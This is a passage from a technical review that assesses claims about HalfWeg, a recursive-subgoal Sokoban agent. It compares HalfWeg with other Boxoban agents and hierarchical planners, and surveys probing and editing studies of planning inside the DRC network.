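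Scrambling the landmarks would help show whether they guide the agent's moves. HalfWeg could replace each 64-move landmark with one from another level, or with a board from the same level with the boxes in different places, and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent solved just as many levels, the landmark could not have been important. If it began pushing boxes towards their positions in the false landmark, that would be strong evidence that the landmark guides its moves. Repeating the test for each distance could show which levels of the hierarchy matter.

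### Is a single call planning?

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A single call to PL₅ clearly meets the first condition because it produces a sequence of future moves.

It does not really meet the second. The emulator computes the exact result of each first half, but HalfWeg uses it only as the starting point for the second half, and never compares it with an alternative or goes back to try something else. The landmark network might compare routes internally before it predicts a board, but none of the experiments tested for this.

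The finished plan trivially meets the third condition, because the agent carries out the plan's moves. The more interesting question is whether the landmarks influence those moves, and answering it requires the scrambling experiment.

HalfWeg is much more plausibly planning when it uses search. It forms hundreds or thousands of plans, runs them in the emulator, compares where they end and acts on the best. In the simpler 36-target test without search, HalfWeg checks 36 finished plans and needs only one to succeed. In both cases the comparison happens outside the networks, and the emulator makes it exact. The 90.2% score is therefore good evidence that a program can plan with HalfWeg's policies, but much weaker evidence about whether the policies plan when the program calls them once.

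Pastukhov also points out that HalfWeg makes good use of extra computation, which is one of the behavioural signs of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed. However, almost any policy that varies its behaviour will solve more levels if it gets several attempts at each and only needs to succeed once. When Orseau and colleagues gave their flat policy up to 100 attempts at each level instead of one, its score rose from 66.9% to 86.6%.

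### HalfWeg beside other Boxoban agents

Other agents have taken the same unfiltered test, but their training, computation and number of moves differed. In the table, each move or expanded position counts as one network evaluation.

| Agent | Training steps | Network evaluations per level | Most moves allowed | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfWeg, one call | not stated | 63 | 128 | 12.9% |
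| HalfWeg, 36 targets | not stated | 2,268 | 128 | 46% |
| HalfWeg, 36 targets with 1,000 searches each | not stated | 2.3 to 4.5 million | 256 | 90.2% |
| Flat policy, one attempt (Orseau and colleagues) | 3.5 billion | about 94 | 200 | 66.9% |
| Flat policy, up to 100 attempts | 3.5 billion | about 3,300 | 200 per attempt | 86.6% |
| Flat policy with LevinTS | 3.5 billion | about 6,600 | no limit | 100% |
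| DRC (Guez and colleagues) | 1 billion | up to 120 | 120 | 99% |
| Best recurrent agent (Anokhin and colleagues) | 50 million | up to 120 | 120 | 98.7% |
| Best non-recurrent agent (Anokhin and colleagues) | 50 million | up to 120 | 120 | 93.0% |

At its best, HalfWeg left almost 10% of the levels unsolved, compared with about 1% for DRC in 2019. A plain convolutional network in the experiments by Guez and colleagues solved 92%, slightly more than HalfWeg did with search. Agents have also become much faster to train since 2019. Anokhin and colleagues reached 98.7% with a twentieth of DRC's training steps. They cite a score of 94.5% after 50 million steps for Thinker, which plans with a learned model of the game.

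The difference in computation is even greater. HalfWeg's search used at least 19,000 times as many network evaluations per level as DRC. Each evaluation of DRC's network takes more computation than one of HalfWeg's, but far less than 19,000 times as much. DRC also had to act in the game itself and couldn't undo a bad push, while HalfWeg could try thousands of plans in the emulator and discard the failures.

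It is therefore fairer to compare HalfWeg with other search methods, but that doesn't favour it either. LevinTS solved every level with several hundred times fewer evaluations than HalfWeg. LAMA, a general-purpose planner that uses no learning, also solved all 1,000 levels, expanding about 3,200 positions per level. Search does not guarantee success, however. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) reports that PUCT, another search method, solved fewer than 800 Sokoban problems despite having more time than its rivals.

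HalfWeg's 90.2% is also not directly comparable with the other agents' scores because of the limit on moves. DRC and the agents trained by Anokhin and colleagues had to finish within 120 moves, but HalfWeg's solutions averaged 214.7 with the larger search. If none had more than 256 moves, then at most 30% of them, covering about 27% of the test levels, can have had 120 or fewer. This is not an estimate of what HalfWeg could achieve under a 120-move limit, since it might have done better if its search had favoured shorter plans.

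Pastukhov is right that HalfWeg's networks are small, with about 690,000 parameters compared with 2.0 million for DRC and 52.6 million for the largest network tested by Guez and colleagues. HalfWeg also learned a more general skill than these agents, since it can try to reach any board, not only a solved one. But a value iteration network in the same experiments solved 56% of the levels without search, using only about 63,000 parameters. HalfWeg's small size therefore doesn't fully explain its low scores without search, and "comparable to state-of-the-art" is not a fair description of the results.

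The unfiltered levels are also the easiest of the three Boxoban sets, and Pastukhov reports no results on the others. Guez and colleagues made the medium set from levels that a trained agent could not solve in ten attempts, and made the hard set the same way with a stronger agent. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. *ExPoSe* (2022) compares search methods only on the hard set, because all of them could solve almost every unfiltered and medium test level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) evaluates a DRC agent on medium and hard levels, although the agent was trained on unfiltered ones. Testing HalfWeg on the medium and hard sets would show whether its landmarks help more when a level requires planning far ahead.

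## Did the hierarchy emerge, and without domain knowledge?

Pastukhov's main claim is that the HalfWeg agent learned its subgoals and policies "end-to-end from scratch, without any domain knowledge, demonstrations, or manually defined abstractions". HalfWeg's modest results on Sokoban do not settle this claim, because an agent can learn for itself how to divide a problem into parts and still score badly. Several of the claim's terms are ambiguous, and it holds up much better on some readings than on others.

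### What exists before training

HalfWeg would split a problem recursively even before training, when its networks' parameters are random. The plan would be useless, but a call to PL₅ would still predict 31 landmarks in five layers and pass each one to the policy below, because the program makes those calls whatever the networks output.

Neither the depth nor the timing of the hierarchy could have come out differently in training. Pastukhov set the number of policies to six, and the program fixes how far ahead each landmark should be, from 4 to 64 moves. The action network can shorten a piece of the route by outputting a stop, but neither network can skip a level or add a split. Easy and hard puzzles both take 63 passes through the networks.

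The content of the landmarks passes the test. Nothing in the program specifies which box to move first or where to push it from, and the landmarks differ from puzzle to puzzle. But HalfWeg's landmark network learns only to predict where a good plan will have got to by a certain time, which may not be a useful place to divide the problem. Its training examples are boards at fixed points along the best plan found. If that plan gets its first box home on move 23, the network isn't trained on that board as a landmark, and the nearest examples come from moves 16 and 32.

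Training therefore produced the content of the subgoals, within a recursive decomposition that Pastukhov had designed.

### Joint training without a shared objective

"End-to-end" often means that one measure of error trains every part of a system, with corrections passing back from the final output through each part. HalfWeg's two networks each have their own measure of error, so if a landmark misleads the action network, no correction passes back to the landmark network. The landmark network also receives no reward when the policy below reaches its landmark.

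No reward for solving the puzzle passes between the levels of the hierarchy either. Training compares plans by how close they end to a target board taken from the agent's own past exploration. Pastukhov describes no extra credit for solving a puzzle.

The levels help one another through the plans they find, and they all improve together from scratch, unlike in methods that train one level at a time. The training is "end-to-end" in this looser sense.

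Other systems also keep their levels separate, as HalfWeg does. Director's lower level, for example, never received the task reward, but its upper level did, so training favoured goals that helped with the task. HalfWeg's landmark network gets no such feedback about individual landmarks.

### Learning by copying a search

Both networks learn by imitating plans, but this is still reinforcement learning because the plans come from HalfWeg's own search. This is a well-established method, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced as expert iteration. A slow tree search, the expert, finds better moves than a fast neural network, the apprentice, would choose alone. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, then guides the next round of search, which makes the expert stronger too.

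*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods that alternate between finding improvements to a policy and fitting the policy to them. Expert iteration looks several steps ahead for an improvement instead of the usual one. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi, belongs to the same family.

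HalfWeg fits this pattern closely enough to count as reinforcement learning. Its expert is cruder than AlphaZero's, because it tries random stored boards as subgoals and has no network to estimate how promising a position is. But the phrase "purely from learning" omits the large role of search, which discovers the better plans that the agent then learns to produce without searching. The agent needs an emulator to search in, because otherwise it would have no better plans to copy.

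### What HalfWeg was given

HalfWeg used no human solutions, whereas kSubS learned from games that another agent had already solved. Pastukhov describes no rules about corners or stuck boxes, and no estimate of how far a position is from a solution. If "domain knowledge" means advice about how to play, HalfWeg had almost none.

It did have four other kinds of help:

| What HalfWeg had | What HalfWeg used it for | Where it is easy to provide | Where it is hard to provide |
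|---|---|---|---|
| An emulator that can start from any state | Searching for plans, replanning halfway | Board games, physics simulators | Physical robots, dealings with people |
| A symbolic board | Seeing exactly where everything is | Most puzzles and board games | Camera images, free text |
| A distance between any two states | Choosing which plan to copy | Movement across open ground | Mathematical proofs, computer programs |
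| Solved states written in advance | Telling the agent what to aim for | Reaching a place, arranging objects | Chess, open-ended design |

The emulator is the most important, since HalfWeg uses it in training and during every call. Copying a plan also makes sense only if the same moves have the same result each time, which is true in Sokoban but not in an environment with chance events.

The distance may contain the most hidden knowledge, because it determines which plans the networks copy, and a good distance can be hard to find. On a Rubik's Cube, the number of misplaced stickers is a poor guide to how many turns remain. Even for a robot arm, the shortest safe route may first lead away from the target to get round an obstacle.

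A solved Sokoban board is easy to write down, apart from the player's position. In chess, millions of different positions are checkmate, so a player cannot name the final position in advance. HalfWeg would need another way to choose its target for chess.

A reviewer's comments on a different Sokoban paper, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), give a useful standard for a general method. The reviewer asked for a representation and a way of generating easier and harder subproblems that both work in any domain, and for tests in several domains. HalfWeg does well at generating subproblems, because it can take two boards from its own experience and practise getting from one to the other. This would work in any environment with an emulator and a way to measure the distance between states. The reviewer also objected to rewriting Sokoban so that the agent chooses only pushes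 and never has to walk, whereas HalfWeg learns to walk as well. But its networks take a Sokoban board as input, and Pastukhov tested it only on Sokoban.

### The best defence of the claim

A defender could compare the six levels to the layers of an image-recognition network. The designer chooses the number of layers, but researchers still say the network learned to detect edges and faces. Halving a route is just as general an idea. It doesn't depend on boxes or walls, and the same small network predicts landmarks at every distance. People also say AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, although it had the rules and an exact way to simulate moves.

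This defends "from scratch" well, and "without domain knowledge" fairly well if that phrase refers to strategy. It is a weaker defence of "emerge". Researchers who say that face detectors emerged in an image network are describing what the layers compute, and don't usually claim that the layers themselves emerged. The equivalent claim for HalfWeg would be that it learned useful landmarks for a recursive planner without demonstrations. That is still an interesting result, and the evidence supports it much better than the claim about decomposition.

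### Fixed halving, trained on the cost of the route

Other recursive planners differ in which parts are designed and which are learned. In sub-goal trees, Jurgenson and colleagues also fixed the depth and the halving rule, but they trained every level on the task itself. The program scores each finished segment. Training then makes a midpoint more likely if the stretch of route it divides scores well, and less likely if the stretch scores badly. Every level is therefore trained on the results of its own choices, unlike HalfWeg's landmark network.

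They tested this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach round a wall without hitting it. A sequential planner, which proposed its subgoals in order from the start, provided the comparison. Success rates are for 100 pairs of start and goal positions not used in training, averaged over three runs:

| Levels of splitting | Subgoals | Sub-goal tree | Sequential planner |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
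| 1 | 1 | 89.6% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 97.3% | 48.7% |

The sequential planner performed worse with more subgoals, while the tree planner still performed well. But a third level of splitting didn't improve the tree planner's results, so this task gives no reason to use deeper trees.

Jurgenson and colleagues gave up joint training to get these results. They trained the lowest level first, froze it, and used it as the starting point for the next, because this made training more stable. They also evaluated each segment separately, after resetting the robot to the segment's start, so an error in one segment could not affect the next, whereas HalfWeg runs without these resets.

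A smaller experiment, using a point that moves among obstacles, tested whether the subgoals helped. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy ended on average 0.58 units from its target. The same policy ended 0.29 units away when it followed subgoals from a tree, although its collision rate rose from 2% to 6%. Since the policy was unchanged, the improvement in distance must have come from the subgoals. No comparable result exists for HalfWeg's landmarks.

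### Splitting only where it helps

*Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning*, by Parascandolo, Buesing and colleagues, relaxes the fixed depth. For each piece of a route, a search considers adding one of several possible subgoals or none. It values a plan by multiplying the chances that a lower-level policy will complete each piece. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of reaching a distant room directly, a 90% chance of reaching a doorway, and an 80% chance of getting from there to the room. Going through the doorway gives it a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance, so the search should add the doorway as a subgoal. If the robot could already cross the next corridor reliably, another subgoal there wouldn't improve its chances much. Some parts of a plan can therefore have more levels than others, up to a maximum set by the designers.

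The search uses two trained networks, one that proposes subgoals and one that estimates how likely part of a route is to succeed. Before training, it solved fewer than 2% of unseen 21x21 mazes, with 200 evaluations allowed per maze. With training, it reached any given success rate in 5 to 10 times fewer episodes than a standard search that chose its subgoals in order.

The trained network tended to propose subgoals about halfway along the route. The designers had encouraged this through the training examples, each of which consisted of a start, an end and the state halfway between them in time. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that other examples would have led to a different way of planning. If the intermediate state always came just after the start, for instance, the network would learn to plan forwards one small step at a time.

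In a harder version, the same search guided a simulated four-legged robot. The standard search failed to learn this task because it kept proposing subgoals too close together, even in long corridors that the robot could walk down without them. The divide-and-conquer search found a more suitable spacing. To some extent, then, both depth and spacing depended on what the robot could do. But the search also had a map of each maze, and the designers had trained the robot to walk beforehand, so the system only had to learn to plan using a skill that already worked.

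### A planner that calls itself

*Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between* (Redlich, 2024) describes the Recursive Tree Planner, which combines expert iteration with a hierarchy. The planner searches forward through possible actions, one of which can be a call to another copy of the planner with a smaller goal and its own policy. Each policy learns by imitating successful plans, and the search then uses it to choose what to try first. A lower planner can finish when it reaches its subgoal rather than after a fixed number of moves. Any level can also use primitive actions to refine a plan.

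Redlich set the number of levels at two or three and gave the planner an exact simulator. In a four-room puzzle, policies at all three levels learned together from 10 solved examples, and the planner then solved every test puzzle. Like HalfWeg, this shows that several levels can learn at once by copying a search. But the puzzle did not need three levels, since a flat planner could also solve it in about a quarter of a second.

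Hierarchy mattered more for stacking blocks. A flat search took 1,874 seconds to stack three blocks and could not stack four in 10,000 seconds. A two-level search that could call "grab" and "place on" as skills took 23 seconds for three blocks and 623 for five. After learning an upper-level policy from three-block problems, the planner stacked five in 7.2 seconds. The designer chose the two skills, so the division of the task did not emerge here. The learned policy for using them still transferred to a harder problem.

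The planner also used skills in ways nobody had intended. In one test it had to place a block it was already holding on top of a stack, with only skills for grabbing and for avoiding obstacles. It applied the avoidance skill to the held block, which lifted the block high enough to clear an obstacle. It then applied the grabbing skill to the second block in the stack, which set the held block down on top. The designer had supplied every skill, but the planner found a new way to combine them. This is a clearer case of emergence than the number of levels in the same system.

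### Unlimited subroutine calls

The depth of a hierarchy can emerge only if the agent can vary the number of levels it uses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019) describes RGoal, an agent with this ability. Each subroutine is a policy for reaching one landmark. While running one subroutine, the agent can call another, and it keeps a stack of unfinished goals to return to. It learns when to call a subroutine, and which one, by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the designers do not specify which subroutines may use which others.

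RGoal learned to travel between 20 landmarks in a maze. Ichisugi and colleagues chose the landmarks and allowed calls only at those squares. The agent lost 1 point for each step along the grid and each call. They limited how many goals the stack could hold. A limit of 0 made the agent flat, and a limit of 1 gave it two levels with no recursion.

Higher limits generally made learning faster, because the agent could reuse one route as part of many others, but learning was slightly slower with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 4. The flat agent had the best score in the end, because going through a landmark often means a small detour. When Ichisugi and colleagues gradually reduced random exploration, the agent eventually found the best policy, which made no calls.

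In this maze, recursion helped mainly while the agent was learning. This agrees with evidence from two-level agents that hierarchy often helps by improving exploration. A researcher who examined only the fully trained agent might therefore find no hierarchy, even though hierarchy had helped to train it.

### Inventing subgoals as needed

RGoal could choose its depth but not its landmarks. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) lets an agent find both. The agent moves around a 25x25 grid of items and must pick up one of each type in order. It can sense nearby items and whether it has just picked something up, but it has no direct record of which types it has already collected.

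The agent starts with random actions and learns simple rules about their effects. It might learn that moving forward when facing a type 3 item usually fails to pick it up. It then looks for earlier events that would make its policies succeed more often. If having picked up a type 2 item raises their success rate by at least 0.2, the agent adds "has type 2" to what it can sense, and getting a type 2 item becomes a subgoal. It can repeat the process for that subgoal, with no limit on the number of levels.

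With one type of item, the agent found no subgoals and needed none. With three types, Demin and Ponomaryov compared it with an agent that could find only one subgoal. The restricted agent struggled, while the unrestricted one performed well after its first round of learning, which followed 2,000 random actions. The depth of the hierarchy therefore depended on the task, which HalfWeg's design does not allow.

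The task was very simple, though. The three types of item required a chain of only two subgoals before the final one, and the environment almost determined what those subgoals were. Performance was also unstable, because the agent wandered at random whenever no useful item was nearby. Demin and Ponomaryov call the results preliminary. The results show that an agent can learn a hierarchy of variable depth, but not that the approach would work on a task like Sokoban.

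### Depth from the shape of the task

Another approach looks for a hierarchy in the layout of the environment. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Şimşek, 2023) starts from a graph of how an agent can move between states. It looks for groups of states with many connections to each other and few to the outside, such as the squares of a room, and repeats this at several scales. It generates the skills automatically, including when each one starts and ends and which other skills it uses. These hierarchies considerably improved learning in a wide range of environments. The method needs the graph, which could be far too big to build for a large puzzle.

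Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, search recordings of successful behaviour for gates, which are narrow regions that every recorded route of a certain kind has to cross, like the doorway between two rooms. Their program then searches between each pair of gates for smaller ones and stops when none stand out. Shi and Li wrote the rule for detecting a gate, but the data determine how many gates there are and how deep the recursion goes.

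One test used gates from recordings of a four-legged robot to guide a simulated humanoid through the same maze. On a task with more than one possible route, adding the smaller gates raised the humanoid's success rate from 70% to 96%. Without them, the humanoid tended to get stuck between widely spaced gates. On another task in the same maze, where the problem was how the robot moved, the smaller gates made no significant difference. In recordings of a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, the recursion found an early "grasp" stage and a late "place" stage within each of the four subtasks.

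Gates from one body remained useful for another, which is good evidence that recursive subgoals can reflect real structure in a task. But Shi and Li did not train an agent from scratch, because their method needs recordings of successful attempts to start. The recursion also never went deeper than two levels.

| System | Number of levels | Where the splits fall | What the designers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
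| HalfWeg | Six | Fixed numbers of moves | Emulator, distance, solved boards |
| Sub-goal trees | Fixed | Midpoints | Cost of a route, resets |
| Divide-and-conquer search | Varies, up to a maximum | Anywhere, with training that favours the middle | Map, walking policy |
| Recursive Tree Planner | Two or three | Where a lower planner finishes | Simulator, which skills to call |
| RGoal | Varies, up to a limit | At given landmarks | The landmarks |
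| Multilevel subgoal discovery | Varies | At states the agent finds useful | Sensors, final goal |
| Recursive gates | Varies, at most two seen | At narrow passages | Successful recordings, detection rule |

None of the systems that can vary their depth provides evidence that an agent would choose close to six levels. Most of their tasks were mazes or similarly simple environments, which may not reward deep recursion. The result could differ in Sokoban, where nobody has yet let an agent choose its depth.

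### What a strong demonstration would need

HalfWeg could be adapted to test this. At each split, the landmark network could either propose no landmark, as in divide-and-conquer search, or place one at any distance. Each network call would carry a small penalty to discourage unnecessary splits. An upper limit, preferably much higher than six, would replace Pastukhov's six levels.

If depth then emerged, the agent should use few levels on puzzles with short solutions and more on those with long ones, and separate training runs should settle on similar depths. An agent that always used the maximum depth, or that split at random, would show only what the program allowed. The landmarks should also fall at points that matter, such as just after a box clears a narrow passage, more often than evenly spaced landmarks would. Since RGoal's hierarchy disappeared once it had learned the best routes,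 a researcher would have to measure depth throughout training, and on new puzzles that the agent could not yet solve without splitting.

The agent would also have to benefit from the depth it chose. With the same training and number of network calls, it should solve more of the hard puzzles than either a flat agent or versions limited to two or three levels. Replacing its higher landmarks with wrong ones should make it fail in predictable ways.

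A claim about domain knowledge would need different evidence. The same program, with the same settings, should work on several unrelated tasks, including at least one where nobody can write down the final state in advance and one where the agent has to learn its own model of the environment. Errors in a learned model would make replanning from the halfway point much less reliable, because the agent would be starting from a board its model had predicted, which might be wrong.

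## Do agents with no built-in hierarchy learn plans or subgoals inside?

HalfWeg is programmed to divide every problem in two. Any plan or subgoals in an agent with no built-in hierarchy must have come from training, and researchers have to find them among thousands of unlabelled numbers. They have made the most progress with DRC, the agent that solved 99% of the unfiltered Boxoban test levels in 2019, and more recently with models trained to predict other agents' actions.

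### Several rounds of computation per move

DRC is short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory that it updates at every step. In a ConvLSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, so each square of a Sokoban level has its own set of numbers, 32 per layer in the standard version. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of the squares around it.

Guez and colleagues stacked several of these layers and ran the whole stack several times before each move, calling each run a tick. DRC(3,3), the version later researchers have studied most, has three layers and three ticks, so information passes through nine layers of computation before the agent moves. The memory then carries over to the next move.

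The network has no built-in emulator or subgoals, and nothing else in its design makes it look ahead. It was trained with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated. Its grid-shaped memory does suit Sokoban, though, because the game is played on a grid. When Guez and colleagues used LSTMs without the grid layout, the agent solved 74% of the test levels.

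They also tested whether DRC benefited from extra computation before acting. They held the agent still for up to 10 steps at the start of each medium-difficulty level, which gave the network more ticks but no new information. DRC solved about 5% more levels, while an agent with an ordinary LSTM did not improve. DRC(3,3) also generalised well from little data. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

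Rules of thumb might still explain these results, so researchers had to look inside the network.

### Reading future moves in the memory

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps and then looked for a plan with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. For every square on the board, their probes predicted two things:

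- from which direction the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did;
- in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did.

Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The researchers found the correct answers by watching the rest of the episode, so a successful probe can predict the agent's future behaviour from its present memory.

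A probe might compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues limited this risk by giving the main probes only the 32 numbers for a single square, which left them just 160 weights to learn. They also trained control probes on the visible board instead of the memory, and these did far worse. Including the neighbouring squares in the input helped the controls a lot but hardly helped the main probes. The network evidently stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

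The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Reading the memory after each tick showed some routes growing forward from a box and others backward from a target, sometimes several at once. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer detour. In another, the planned targets for two boxes changed before the agent had pushed either box. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks.

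Bush and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often the network revises a bad plan. In a more systematic test, they compared 50 snapshots of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a snapshot's plan, the more additional levels it solved when it had five steps to think. This is a correlation, and both measures could have risen because the agent was getting better at everything.

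### Changing the plan

The strongest evidence comes from editing the memory. Each probe has a set of weights for each answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding those weights to the memory at a square should make the network treat that answer as part of its plan. Bush and colleagues tried this on levels they designed with both a short and a long solution. Depending on the type of level, the agent could choose between a short and a long path either for walking to the boxes or for pushing the last box to its target.

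Left alone, the agent took the short option. The researchers marked squares on that route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size. There were 200 levels of each type:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
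|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied widely between sets of random weights, but edits using the probe weights worked much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

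These levels were simple, and an edit might fail in a crowded puzzle. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a tougher test on about 24,000 situations from the hard Boxoban set. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's next action as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could not be retrieved from. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without trapping the box 82.5% of the time. Editing the planned direction of the agent itself worked far less often, 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% when only one alternative had to work.

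The edits failed to make DRC push the boxes into dead ends, which an agent that blindly followed its memory would have done. When the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, DRC usually formed a better one and followed it. Both results suggest that DRC checks its plans in some way before acting on them.

### How the network builds a route

A probe shows that information is present but not how the network produced it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by four of the researchers behind the 2024 study, traced much of the process in the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers across all the squares, so there are 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and found 59 "path channels", which are active on the squares where the agent will later move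 or push a box in a certain direction. The other 37 stored the next move, the positions of objects, or nothing the researchers could identify.

To check these labels, the researchers erased the information selected channels carried over from earlier moves, but let the network recompute what it could from the latest view of the board. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. The number of channels does not explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

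They also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action:

| What the researchers edited | Action changed as intended |
|---|---:|
| Next-move channels, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, through a probe | 20.7% |

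The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the move the agent is about to make. The box-movement result provides more. Agent-movement channels have a lower score partly because they affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was.

The network builds a route in roughly five stages, several of which go on at the same time:

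1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Those for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which stop the route from running through them.
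4. If a route hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few squares, which lets another route take over.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one 20x20 level, a route growing backward from the target passed a junction and later hit a wall. It faded back to the junction, and a new route grew from there in another direction and joined the one coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative value at the wall to a positive one, the original route never faded, and the finished plan went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in channels that store moves far in the future, but only 48.9% of the time in channels for the next 10 or so moves, where negative values have other uses.

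The agent may need to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square. A single arrow cannot represent both pushes, so the network uses separate channels for near and distant moves. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first push is over.

The researchers also used their account to fix a failure. The agent had trained only on 10x10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers strengthened the weights that maintain and extend routes, the agent solved a 40x40 level without retraining. This fix would have been hard to find without knowing what the weights did. The main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a network with a multiplier of 1.4 getting stuck in a loop.

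The competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Four other separately trained networks developed the same kinds of channels and route-extending weights, so the mechanism was not specific to one training run.

### Does the network search?

Researchers have disagreed about what to call this process. Bush and colleagues say it resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two halves meet. This is often much faster than searching from one end.

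Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of a plan, since their box probe could read at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. But they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC did not search, because they had not found competing plans in its memory at once and no probe could read the value the network assigned to a plan. The benefit from extra thinking was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on the same level.

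The later work on path channels answers the first objection. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the memory at the start, and one suppressed the other within about two moves. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active. The comparison with A* also seems less of a problem now. A* examines positions one after another, whereas DRC extends all its routes together, so there is little reason to expect the same levels to be slow for both.

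It is harder to tell whether DRC evaluates routes. It usually picks the shorter of two, but apparently only because a shorter route connects first. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. DRC chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger signal. So the network compares routes by how soon and how strongly they connect, not by how many moves they take.

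It seems fair to call this a search for box routes, but it is much less clear whether DRC also searches over whole solutions. Boxes get in each other's way, so the order of the pushes matters as much as the routes. The researchers could not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason.

Even so, DRC meets the three conditions for planning better than a single call to HalfWeg does. It forms routes, drops those that hit obstacles, and acts on the ones that remain. Unlike HalfWeg, it can also revise the start of a plan before moving, and it does this without an emulator.

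### Planning spread over several moves

Trained DRC agents sometimes walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces their reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, most starting in the first five steps. They suspected that circling gives the network time to finish its plan before the agent makes a push it cannot undo.

Several experiments support this. The decoded plans improved faster during the detours than at the same stage of other episodes. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early detours. The researchers also retrained the agent with the option of doing nothing, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of circling, while the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. In levels that the agent could solve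 only when given six steps to think, it pushed the first box onto its target about four steps too early without them.

Two papers from September 2026 examined how much of the planning has to happen before each move. Anokhin and colleagues trained Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per move. At each of several compute budgets, they varied the number of layers and gave networks with fewer layers more computation per layer, so the total stayed about the same. Agents whose memory carried over from move to move stopped improving at two to four layers. Agents without that memory did worse at every budget, and at the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers.

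Anokhin and colleagues then used the probes from Bush and colleagues to compare agents with two and four layers. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent kept planning as it moved, caught up over the next few moves, and performed almost as well overall. This helps explain why DRC can work with so little computation per move, and why it benefits from a detour at the start.

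Rusch and colleagues studied the opposite case, a looped policy that remembers nothing between moves and so has to work everything out afresh each time. It stops looping when its choice of move has settled. They took 50,000 levels that the policy had not trained on, found the best solution to each with a solver, and trained probes to predict the pushes in that solution. The probes identified the next push 50% of the time after one loop and 75% after 16 loops. Accuracy rose from 30% to 45% for the fourth push, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. That was still better than the 16% that probes achieved from the board before any looping.

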